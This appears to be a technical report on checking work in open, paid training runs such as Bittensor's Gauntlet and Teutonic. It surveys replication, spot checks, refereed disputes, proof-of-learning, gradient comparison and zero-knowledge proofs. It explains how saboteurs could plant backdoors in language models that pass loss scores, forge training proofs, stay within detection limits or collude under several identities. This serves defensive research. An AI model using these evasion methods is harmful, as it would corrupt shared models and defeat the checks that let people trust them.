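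Learn Bittensor describes free-riders who worked well at first, then switched off their machines and kept earning from their existing ratings. The fast checks should deal with them quickly, because four missed rounds take less than six minutes and cut the data score to a third of its value. A contributor who kept sending useless submissions on time and in the right format would last longer. If it passed half its data checks, its data score would take about ten tests, or over two hours, to fall as far. Poor loss rankings would probably push it out sooner.

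A saboteur could use the same delay to send harmful updates after weeks of honest work. Hidden changes are a greater problem than visible damage, which the organisers could undo.

### Backdoors and the loss score

Neither report describes a test with a planted backdoor. Lidin and colleagues do say that contributors whose malicious behaviour the scoring fails to detect remain a risk, and the formulas suggest that a backdoor belongs in this category. Suppose a saboteur trains honestly to get an update $h$, then adds a small malicious change $b$. For a small trial step, the loss score is approximately

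$$\beta\langle g,h\rangle+\beta\langle g,b\rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the validator's sample. The first term is the reward for honest work, and the second is the effect of the backdoor on ordinary text. If $b$ is at right angles to $g$, the second term is zero. In a model with billions of parameters, many possible changes come close to that. The data score would hardly change either, because the honest part of the update still fits the assigned data.

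This is an inference rather than an experimental result, and a large or clumsy change could still raise the loss. But the experiments on poisoned training data support it, since models with backdoors scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. If the inference is right, a saboteur that kept doing good work could stay in the top group, add a little of the backdoor at any time, and still collect its full reward.

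Gauntlet makes the problem harder by letting contributors choose their own settings and use extra data. An unusual update therefore doesn't break the rules, and it may come from somebody who has found a better way to train.

### The validator with the most money

Bittensor's validators put down a stake and can lose some of it for dishonest scoring. The network combines the scores of several validators to set payments, but Lidin and colleagues chose updates more simply, by having the validator with the largest stake publish a list of top contributors. That validator also provides the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. Everyone else has reason to follow its list, because a contributor who averages different updates will end up with a different model from the others and lose rewards.

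This validator could presumably leave out honest contributors or include a saboteur, regardless of the formulas. It can also disrupt training by accident. Covenant AI reports that during the Covenant-72B run, the validator sometimes ran out of memory or became unstable in other ways, which could put contributors out of sync.

*Bittensor Protocol* draws on nearly two years of data from all active subnets and warns that somebody could take control of the network by acquiring most of the stake. It proposes capping large stakes at the 88th percentile. A cap would make a majority harder to acquire, but it wouldn't remove the risk in Gauntlet, where one validator supplies the list. Lidin and colleagues say several validators could share this job in future versions.

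### Games with the rewards

Contributors also respond to payment rules in ways that are neither fraud nor sabotage. Before Templar's shared runs, contributors on Subnet 9 each trained a whole model, and the contributor with the best model received the entire reward. Quinque and colleagues say this encouraged people to hoard their models, and they designed their own pipeline system to pay in proportion to work done instead.

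Covenant AI had a different problem with the 72-billion-parameter run. *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, published by TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community, reports that hardware costs and token prices left contributors little room to improve their methods, and that performance did not keep improving as it had in earlier, smaller runs.

The team then tried a contest called Crusades, which paid contestants for fast training code. Validators ran each submission on standard GPUs and measured how much of the hardware's theoretical speed it used. Contestants "broke" the first version within a day, though the recap doesn't explain how, and the team had to replace it. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the organisers destroyed 95% of the contributors' usual rewards during the contest, and all of them whenever they detected an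 exploit. The winner could still earn about 5,000 dollars a day, so contestants had a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its report. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, who accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of a network that is supposed to have no single ruler. Dare said that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to pressure the company. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

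In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend those payments. It isn't clear from the published accounts who is right. Either way, contributors to a paid run depend on whoever controls the payments. If Dare is right, one person could stop payments to an entire run without changing its scoring system.

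Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* claims that some people connected with Templar have since moved to OpenAgents, a rival network, though OpenAgents has an obvious interest in saying so.

### One winner at a time

Within days, Steeves restarted Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. He co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet report, and in TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* he says that he wrote Templar's original mechanism. He now considers it too limited, because it pushed everyone towards the same hardware and left them little to optimise.

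Teutonic doesn't average updates at all. Contributors take the current best model, the "king", and train it further in any way they like. A validator then compares the challenger with the king on the same $n$ stretches of text. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model card for the first competition, describes the comparison. For each stretch, the validator subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's and calculates the average improvement:

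$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{\text{king}}-L_i^{\text{challenger}}\right)$$

To allow for luck, it recalculates this average 10,000 times on random selections of the results and finds a value that the true improvement very probably exceeds. The challenger wins only if this value is above 0.0015. An exact copy of the king earns nothing because its improvement is zero.

The competition ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, with 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king. The best model, with 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these figures, and Dendrite Holdings doesn't say whether anyone checked for test questions in the training data. Teutonic has since prepared an untrained model with 110 billion parameters for another competition.

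At launch, Teutonic paid the whole reward to the current king, much as Subnet 9 had done. This may bring back hoarding, because a contributor with a large improvement could release it in small steps and win several times.

The design also gives a saboteur far more influence than Gauntlet did. A contributor to the earlier runs accounted for about one-fifteenth of an average, whereas a winning challenger supplies every parameter of the model that the others then train. To win, a saboteur would have to lower the loss by only a little more than 0.0015, which reduces perplexity by about 0.15%, and adding a backdoor need not prevent that. Later winners might train the backdoor away, but they would have no particular reason to.

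The model card documents no safety training and doesn't name the 12 datasets behind the evaluation. Contributors chose their own data, programs and hardware, and a validator that receives only the finished model can't repeat the training that produced it.

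## Repeating the work: replication, spot checks and disputes

Another machine can redo a contributor's work and compare results if the organiser fixes the starting parameters, the data and all the settings in advance, which Teutonic does not do. Replication gives the same work to several contributors, and a spot check re-runs a randomly chosen part of it. Volunteer science projects repeated work to catch cheats long before anyone trained language models on contributors' computers.

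### Cheats at SETI@home

SETI@home looked for signals from other civilisations in radio telescope recordings. In *SETI@home* (2025), the project team describes a single job in which a volunteer's computer received 107 seconds of data from a narrow band of frequencies and returned a list of at most 30 possible signals.

Volunteers were unpaid, but a web page ranked them by how much work they had done, and some cheated to raise their rank. Biersdorfer (2001) reported in the New York Times article *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* that cheats seemed to have tampered with fewer than 1% of the jobs, but David Anderson, who coordinated the project, estimated that catching them had taken up half its resources in some months. The project eventually sent each job to several volunteers and compared their answers. It could also close a cheat's account, but the cheat could open another.

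Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed checks for networks that pay their participants that take less computing than repeating the work. One was to plant "ringers" in a job, items that will appear in the results if the computer does the work. Anderson replied that ringers could show that a computer had done its work but not that its answer was correct. Ringers would also be hard to use in training, because a gradient adds all the examples together, so a planted answer would not appear separately.

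### Voting

Anderson went on to lead the development of BOINC, the shared platform for volunteer projects. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) explains that the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. Otherwise it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough results match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit. Volunteers get credit only for results that pass. Some jobs, such as testing whether a large number is prime, nearly always have the same answer, so a cheat could return that answer without doing the work. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return numbers from the middle of the calculation.

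Suppose 10% of contributors collude and return the same wrong answer. If three randomly chosen contributors do each job and the majority wins, the wrong answer wins with probability

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

That is an error rate of 2.8% for three times the work. BOINC's method has the same error rate but runs the third copy only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time, so it averages 2.18 copies. A science project might tolerate 2.8% of its results being wrong, but a training run of 20,000 steps would include about 560 bad steps.

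Sarmenta (2002), in *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems*, analysed voting and alternatives to it. He summarises the formulas in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. If a fraction $f$ of contributors are saboteurs and the server waits for $m$ matching results, the error rate is roughly

$$(cf)^m$$

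where $c$ is between 1.7 and 4. Extra copies therefore help a lot when saboteurs are rare. With 10% saboteurs, waiting for three matching results instead of two cuts the error rate from 2.8% to about 0.9%. With 20% saboteurs, Sarmenta estimated that an error rate of one in a million would take more than 32 times the original work.

BOINC can also reduce repeated work by trusting contributors with good records. It counts how many of a contributor's results in a row have been confirmed by another computer. Above a certain number, it replicates only some of that contributor's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. Anderson says this adaptive replication brings the total computing close to that of running each job once, and can keep the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. It suits separate jobs, where a trusted contributor who cheats once spoils only one result. In a training run, however,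 a saboteur could build up a good record and then cheat once, when a check was least likely.

### Checking a few tasks at random

If a validator re-runs a random fraction $q$ of a contributor's tasks, it catches someone who fakes $k$ of them with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Checking 5% of tasks gives a 92% chance of catching a free-rider who fakes 50 tasks, but only a 5% chance of catching a saboteur who cheats once.

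As in the matrix challenge, the validator must choose what to check only after the contributor has handed in its work. Golle and Stuart Stubblebine, a security specialist, used a similar idea to reduce replication. They gave most tasks to just one participant each and some to two or more, so that nobody could tell when it was safe to cheat.

In Sarmenta's version, the server throws away everything that a caught contributor has submitted, has others redo it, and bans the contributor. The whole computation takes $1/(1-q)$ times as long, or about 5% longer for a 5% check. If each contributor does $n$ tasks, the average error rate is at most about

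$$\frac{1}{qne}\times\frac{f}{1-f}$$

where $e\approx 2.718$. With 10% saboteurs, 5% checks and 50 tasks each, that is 1.6%, better than two-of-three voting at a fraction of the cost. But if saboteurs can leave after $l$ tasks and rejoin under new names, the limit becomes roughly $f/(ql)$. For $l=25$ it is 8%, hardly better than the 10% that saboteurs could achieve with no checks at all.

Sarmenta also combined the two methods. His server estimates the probability that a result is correct from the number of contributors who agree on it and the checks they have passed. It keeps handing out the task until that probability is high enough. In simulations with 200 contributors, a fifth of them saboteurs, this achieved an error rate of one in a million with about three times the original work.

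Throwing away a cheat's results is easy when the jobs are independent, but in a training run it means going back to a saved copy of the model.

### Why honest machines disagree

All these methods assume that two honest computers return the same or nearly the same answer. This is difficult to achieve in training because computers round numbers after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101.

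A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of processing threads. Different models of GPU have different numbers of processing units and divide the sum differently. Delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order of the additions. This report calls these differences nondeterminism.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and settings for repeatable calculation. Each type could reproduce its own results exactly but not those of the other types. The differences grew during training, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Models trained on different GPUs can reach similar accuracy but give different answers to individual questions.

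### Making honest results match

One remedy is to accept results that are close enough. BOINC lets each project define how close, which works when rounding errors stay small. In training they grow, so a longer stretch of work needs a wider tolerance, which lets a saboteur alter the results more without being caught. The cosine test in IOTA has this weakness.

For calculations that magnify small errors, BOINC compares results only from computers of the same kind. An open training run could do this by pairing contributors who own the same model of GPU. This wouldn't slow training, but someone with an unusual card might have no partner, or might own the only matching card too.

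Srivastava and colleagues make results from different GPUs match exactly. They calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. A few remain where two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to the whole numbers 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor who repeats the work rounds the same way.

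The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both results round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is near the halfway point, and "ignore" otherwise.

This made the results identical for every pairing of the three GPU types, for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The log for GPT-2 had about 92 million entries per step, and the auditor needed about 21 of them. A trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could falsify some of those entries. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could then choose only among slightly different results of the correct training, and could not plant a backdoor of its choice, but they want the risk studied further.

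The logs may be too large for an open run. GPT-2's log took up at least 18 megabytes per step after compression, with only 512 tokens per step. A contributor to Covenant-72B processed 768 times as many tokens per step. With that many tokens, even a model as small as GPT-2 would need a log of about 14 gigabytes per step. Gaming cards are also slow at 64-bit arithmetic.

RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of operations instead. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps calculates different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each one in the same order. It needs no log, but the GPU can't divide the work in the most efficient way.

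| Method | Measured cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times; logs of 18 to 96 megabytes per step | Needs higher precision, and logs grow with the batch and the model |
| Fixed order (RepOps) | Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 1.67 times as long on an A100 data-centre GPU and 4.74 times as long on the smaller T4 | Works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per contributor |

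These overheads were measured on different models and machines, so they don't show which method is faster. Developers usually train large models mainly with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process much faster than 32-bit ones. Compared with 16-bit training, RepOps would be slower than the table suggests.

### Finding the first false step

Exact results make it possible to settle a dispute without repeating the whole job. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps for this purpose and adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed in 2013 for ordinary programs. Several providers do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power decides which is wrong.

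Suppose two providers each train a model for 20,000 steps from the same starting point:

1. Both send the referee a hash of their final model. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, both send hashes of checkpoints, copies of the model that they saved along the way. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree and the first on which they differ.
3. Both providers re-run the stretch between those two checkpoints and save copies more often. They repeat this until they have found the first step with different results.
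4. Both list every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee finds the first operation that differs.
5. The referee decides who is wrong about that operation.

If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about the input, the referee traces it back to the last agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both accepted. The referee needs to run the operation itself only if they agree on the input but not the output. It can break a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, each needing only dozens of megabytes.

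The providers can't change their claims between the third and fourth steps. Each checkpoint hash covers the hashes of all the operations in the latest training step, so the referee can tell if a provider later submits a different list of hashes.

The 2013 method uses a binary search. The referee asks for the hash at the midpoint, discards the half that doesn't contain the first difference, and repeats. For 20,000 steps this takes about 15 rounds, because

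$$\log_2 20{,}000\approx 14.3$$

Verde sends more hashes in each round. If the providers divide the disputed stretch into 20 parts each time, they need only four rounds.

They could avoid re-running anything by hashing the model after every step, but Arun and colleagues found that hashing an eight-billion-parameter model with its training data structures takes about 15 seconds. Over 20,000 steps that comes to 83 hours. With 20 checkpoints per round, each provider instead repeats

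$$\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20^2}+\frac{1}{20^3}+\cdots\approx 5.3\%$$

of the training, and only if there is a dispute. The saved parameters for a model of this size take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per round, the repeated work falls to about 1%, but the storage rises to a few terabytes.

### One honest provider

A majority vote needs most of the chosen providers to be honest, whereas Verde needs only one. Verde's referee accepts a false result if all of them are dishonest. If 10% of contributors collude and the organiser picks three providers at random, the chance of this is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, compared with a 2.8% chance that a majority vote fails. With two providers, Verde's risk is 1%, which is still lower than that of a vote among three.

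Verde's experiments measure the slowdown from RepOps. Arun and colleagues also programmed the dispute procedure, but they don't report timing a full dispute or testing it against an attacker, so the argument that the referee works depends on the procedure's logic. Two providers training the one-billion-parameter model on A100s would together use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run, or about 9.5 times as much on T4s. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

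RepOps doesn't yet work across several GPUs, so it couldn't reproduce the work of a typical Covenant-72B contributor, who had eight. Arun and colleagues also suggest that a program on a blockchain could act as referee, but Ethereum, the blockchain they discuss, has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search but bring in an auditor only when a client becomes suspicious. The auditor repeats the training, looks for the first point where the results differ, and shows it to a judge, who can repeat that small part. This saves money when everyone is honest, but it is poorly suited to backdoors because a client whose model behaves normally has no reason to call an auditor.

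### Comparing how models behave

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for backdoors without requiring identical results. A client sends the whole training job to one server in stretches of $k$ steps. For $m$ randomly chosen stretches, it also sends the same work to other servers and compares the returned models.

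The comparison uses Zest, which measures how a model's answers change when parts of an input are hidden. Honest servers should produce models that are about equally far apart. A server that also trains a backdoor into its model should produce one that stands out from the group. Jia and colleagues first tried comparing the parameters directly, but an attacker who knew the method could keep a backdoored model's parameters close to those of a clean one. Attackers who knew how Zest worked did not manage to evade it.

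In the main test, eight of 16 servers were malicious and each planted a different backdoor in an image model. The method identified 99.6% of them, even though the honest servers used different random seeds. It also worked against two backdoor attacks on language models. An existing detector that searches finished models for triggers missed half the backdoors when the attackers trained on the poisoned images more slowly.

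The 99.6% applies to stretches that the client replicates. If an attacker needs only one step to plant a backdoor in a run of $T$ steps, the chance that this step falls in a checked stretch is

$$\frac{mk}{T}$$

and $n$ servers perform $mk(n-1)$ extra steps. One of the test runs had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Checking nine of them with three servers would give a 20% chance of covering the attack and add 40% to the work. An attacker who plants a backdoor gradually would be more likely to run into a check, but would have less to hide each time.

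The method also assumes that malicious servers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. It treats the group with the most consistent distances as honest, so several servers with the same backdoor might form that group.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) have a referee judge which of two finished models is more accurate with the help of two rival helpers, at least one of them honest. In the simplest version, both helpers report the models' outputs and the correct answers for a random sample. The first time they disagree, the referee checks that one value and then trusts the helper who was right. A validator too weak to run the models could in principle judge a contest like Teutonic's this way. The work is theoretical, and the most precise guarantees can require an impractical amount of computation from the helpers. The method also wouldn't expose a backdoor in the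 more accurate model.

### Copies that belong to the same person

BOINC sends copies of a task to unrelated computers, but in a permissionless run there is no way to tell whether two names belong to the same person. If an attacker holds 10% of the names and every task goes to two of them, the attacker gets both copies of 1% of the tasks. Its machines can compare assignments and cheat only on those tasks. Over 20,000 tasks, it could submit about 200 false results without causing any disagreement, so neither voting nor Verde's referee would detect them.

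The organiser can avoid this by re-running tasks on its own machines. Re-running every task would require enough computing power to do the whole run itself, so in practice it would have to check a sample, and it would again have a 5% chance of catching a single lie.

A lazy provider can also copy the other's answer. To prevent this, each provider can first publish a hash of its answer combined with its public key, and reveal the answer only after both hashes have been published. Two providers working together can still share the answer privately.

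### Data the referee can't get

Verde's referee needs the starting parameters, the model description and the training data. That rules out contributors who joined because they can't show their data to anyone. Similarly, Srivastava and colleagues' auditor needs a copy of the parameters, which is a problem for a company that wants to keep its model secret.

Even with public data, the referee depends on the providers to produce their checkpoints on request. Srivastava and colleagues treat a trainer who doesn't answer in time as having failed the audit. This rule stops a cheat from escaping the audit by staying silent, but it would also punish an honest volunteer whose internet connection failed during a dispute. Having to store hundreds of gigabytes of checkpoints until the time for disputes had passed would also be a heavy burden for contributors lending gaming PCs.

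### Faithful work on poisoned data

Replication can catch a contributor who swaps even a few documents in its assigned shard, if honest machines produce identical results and one of them repeats the work. But like the random checks of Gorbunov and colleagues, it misses poison that was already in the shard, because every honest provider returns the same poisoned update. The hashes then match, so no dispute goes to the referee.

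## Proofs that training took place

Replicating a training job means running it on at least two machines. A proof of training would let one trainer do the work and hand over evidence that a verifier can check later with much less computation.

### Proof-of-learning

Someone who trains a model can keep earlier versions of its parameters, which a thief who steals the finished model doesn't have. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed using these versions as evidence of training. This evidence could settle a dispute over who trained a model, or let an organiser check the work of untrusted machines.

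The trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps. It also records the settings and which examples it used at each step, with hashes of those examples. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It checks that the starting parameters look like a fresh random draw or come with a proof of their own. Otherwise, a thief could start from the stolen model and call it a lucky guess.
2. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), it measures how far the parameters moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest movements.
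3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, $W_t$, and repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded data and settings. This gives its own version of the next checkpoint, $W'_{t+k}$.
4. It accepts the segment if

$$d(W_{t+k},\,W'_{t+k})\le\delta$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of parameters and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because training is nondeterministic. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps of training an image model on CIFAR-10, the results differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated all 78,000 steps from the same start, with the same data in the same order, the difference was 95.5% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

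Checking the largest weight changes first defeats a simple forgery. A thief trains a new model for a few steps, jumps to the stolen model, and trains it a little further. Every step is genuine except the jump. With 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who checked one random step in each epoch would have only a 1/390 chance of finding the jump. But the jump is far larger than any honest step, so a verifier who sorts the steps by size finds it immediately.

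Jia and colleagues claim that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training. Their argument mainly concerns a forger who works backwards from the final model. To undo one step with learning rate $\eta$, the forger has to find a $W_{t-1}$ for which

$$W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla L(W_{t-1})=W_t$$

Testing even one candidate requires computing a gradient, which takes as much computation as a training step. Jia and colleagues therefore conjecture, without proof, that reversing training in this way never takes less computation than training. They also noticed that a forger who knew $Q$ could exploit their scheme by making $Q$ genuine steps with a huge learning rate in each epoch, because the verifier would check only those steps.

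### Forged proofs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a forger can invent the checkpoints first and then make data to fit them, without reversing the training. The forger draws random starting parameters and rearranges them to lie close to the stolen model. The result still looks random to the verifier, whose test examines only the overall spread of the values. The forger then invents a series of checkpoints between the start and the stolen model, with gaps smaller than the verifier's tolerance. Finally, the forger alters the training images slightly so that training on them hardly moves the parameters. When the verifier repeats a segment, it ends up almost where it began, which is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

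By Zhang and colleagues' count, each forged step took 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step. But the forger can claim a much shorter run. Against 78,000 honest steps, forging is cheaper if the forged run has fewer than

$$\frac{78{,}000}{31}\approx 2{,}516$$

steps. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, forged runs of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed the test and took less time than training. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, and on ten classes of larger photographs. The changes to the images were invisible to the eye.

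The original team, with a new lead author, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that the attack needed lenient settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps and allowed a 10% difference. The attack failed when both numbers were made ten times smaller, and the verifier should choose these settings. But Fang and colleagues also found two attacks that needed less computation and didn't depend on lenient settings.

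One attack exploits the fixed tolerance $\delta$. The forger again invents closely spaced checkpoints, but claims a learning rate close to zero instead of altering images. Training on any data then barely changes the weights, so the verifier's result agrees with the invented checkpoint to within $\delta$. The attack requires no training, and it succeeded even when the verifier repeated every segment.

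The other attack exploits the gap that Jia and colleagues had noticed. The forger makes a few large, genuine steps in each epoch and fills the rest with small, invented ones. In a test with $Q=5$, the verifier chose the genuine steps to check every time.

### Repairs

Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the movement. If $g$ is the movement that the trainer claims and $g'$ is the one that the verifier gets, the new test is

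$$\lVert g-g'\rVert<\alpha\,\min(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert g'\rVert)$$

Suppose the fixed tolerance is 0.1. An honest segment moves the parameters by 1.0 and the verifier's result differs by 0.05, so it passes both tests. A forged segment moves them by 0.01, but the verifier's repetition moves them by only 0.0001. The difference is about 0.01, which passes the fixed test. With $\alpha=1$, the difference would have to be below 0.0001, so the forgery fails. Setting $\alpha=1$ stopped every attack known at the time, though Fang and colleagues couldn't show that it would stop new ones.

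Zhang and colleagues considered a tolerance that shrinks as training converges, but pointed out that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

The predictable choice of segments is easier to fix. Jia and colleagues suggest adding random checks, using a larger $Q$, and testing the model's accuracy during training, because huge steps usually ruin it. Random checks would quickly expose a log that is mostly invented, but they are poor at finding a single false jump, so the verifier still needs to check the largest movements.

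These repairs make forgery harder, but nobody has proved that it must take as much computation as training. Fang and colleagues argue that proving this would require a better theory of how neural networks learn. The proof would have to rule out that knowing the finished model helps someone find a valid path to it with less computation than training takes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a proof-of-training scheme that withstands attack as an unsolved problem.

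### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, study how a trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model. They call any procedure for doing this a proof-of-training-data.

One of their methods makes the trainer commit to a random seed before training. The seed can determine both the starting parameters and the order of the data, so a forger who already has a finished model can't choose starting parameters close to that model's, the way Zhang and colleagues' forger did.

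Another method relies on temporary overfitting. Like Gauntlet's data score, it exploits the fact that a model fits data it has just seen unusually well. The effect fades as training moves on. Suppose a trainer claims to have used some text $x$ between two checkpoints. The verifier can measure how much the loss on that text fell:

$$m(x)=L(W_t,x)-L(W_{t+k},x)$$

The claim is plausible if the loss falls from 2.50 to 2.40 on the claimed text but only from 2.50 to 2.47 on text logged as used much later. If both fall equally, the trainer probably didn't use the claimed text at that stage. The verifier only has to run the model forwards, which takes less compute than repeating the training, and small rounding differences should hardly matter.

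Choi and colleagues report that their checks catch a wide variety of attacks, including every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the overfitting test can examine only data that the verifier has. If a trainer trains on all the data it lists but secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, the model will still overfit to the listed data as expected, and the verifier will have no copy of the poisoned documents to test.

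### Comparing gradients

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, went back to repeating segments of the training but compared gradients instead of parameters. They consider an owner who pays one outside provider to fine-tune a public model. The provider knows how the check works and may cheat in any way, either to save computing or to plant a backdoor.

The owner publishes the starting model, the data and all the settings in advance, so the provider can't claim a learning rate close to zero. The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to them by publishing a hash on a blockchain. To check the work, a committee then repeats the training for intervals selected by a random number. The scheme requires most of the committee to be honest.

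A committee member trains from the start of an interval and produces its own version of the next checkpoint. Using the same batch, it calculates one gradient at its own checkpoint and another at the provider's, then subtracts one from the other entry by entry. It sorts the differences by size and checks that the median is below one limit, the 90th percentile below another, and so on. A second set of limits applies to the differences relative to the size of the gradient. A single total could miss a large change in a few entries. Comparing parameters could miss it too, because scaling and clipping shrink changes to the gradient before they reach the parameters.

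To set the limits, Su and colleagues measured how much honest results varied between ten types of GPU, including Nvidia gaming cards and an AMD data-centre chip. Unlike Verde, their method therefore doesn't require different cards to produce identical results. They tripled the limits for the attack tests.

Su and colleagues tested whether a check could detect four shortcuts by a provider: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision than agreed, and altering part of the input. They tried each shortcut on four models, in 200 out of 1,000 intervals. The check detected every interval with a shortcut and rejected none of the others.

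They also tested an attacker who stays just inside the limits. At each step, it adds as much of a harmful gradient as the check allows:

$$g_{\text{sent}}=g_{\text{honest}}+\lambda\,g_{\text{target}}$$

The attacker tried to reverse 100 predictions in which the model scored the correct answer only slightly higher than the next-best one. These should be among the easiest predictions to change, so preventing all the reversals is a good result. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters.

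| Check | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Overfitting test, as in proof-of-training-data | 86% |
| Zest comparison with six honest servers | 64% |
| Distance between parameters, as in proof-of-learning, after every step | 0% |
| The same, after every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| OVIG, after every step or every 2,000 steps | 0% |

The overfitting test gave no protection, probably because the attacker still trained on all the data it claimed. Zest also did worse than in the earlier study of replicated training, where attackers who knew the method failed to evade it. Su and colleagues tested simplified versions of these rival methods. The rows are only roughly comparable, since adding a check can't really make an attack more successful. But the parameter test also did badly on an image model, where it let 60% of attacks through even when applied after every step.

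Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed these attacks. In a separate experiment with a language model and an image model, Su and colleagues altered 100 steps of a 10,000-step run for each of ten target predictions. All ten attacks succeeded on both models, and accuracy on individual tokens or images changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### What the gradient check costs and misses

For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues recommend intervals of 2,000 steps. If a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals, the procedure adds 14.3% to the computing. That figure doesn't include the computing needed to set the limits. Checking 10% adds 28.4%.

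The provider has to store about 46 gibibytes of checkpoints, compared with 91 tebibytes if it saved one after every step. But in this example it trained only 24.9 million of the model's parameters. If it trained all the parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model, the same number of checkpoints would take up about 144 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

The detection figures apply only to intervals that the committee checks. In the recommended set-up, it checks 25 out of 500, so a provider who cheats in one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. One interval may be enough for an attack that needs only 100 altered steps. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit, which the provider loses if caught, to deter such cheating.

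Honest providers could also fail the check if the limits don't suit their data. When Su and colleagues set the limits using a collection of maths problems and applied them to general instructions, the check rejected 1.1% of honest intervals. If such errors were independent, an honest provider with 25 checked intervals would fail with probability

$$1-0.989^{25}\approx 24\%$$

Su and colleagues assume a rate of 0.5% for the whole audit when they calculate deposits. An organiser would therefore need to set new limits for each substantially different dataset, or choose looser ones, which would give attackers more room. In the opposite direction, with limits set on general instructions and applied to maths, the check rejected no honest intervals.

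### Zero-knowledge proofs

All the methods so far require the verifier to see at least some of the training data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A contributor with private documents could use one to prove the statement

$$\text{I know a dataset } D \text{ such that } h(D)=c \text{ and } F(\theta,D)=\Delta$$

Here $c$ is a hash that the contributor published before training, $\theta$ is the shared model, $F$ is the agreed training calculation and $\Delta$ is the update. The proof works roughly like this:

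1. The contributor expresses the training calculation as a long list of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The list includes the rules for rounding, so there is only one correct result.
2. It carries out the calculation and commits to all the intermediate results.
3. It uses them to construct a short proof that every result follows from the earlier ones. As in Freivalds' test for matrix products, random numbers make it possible to check many equations at once.
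4. The verifier checks the proof, which takes much less work than repeating the training.

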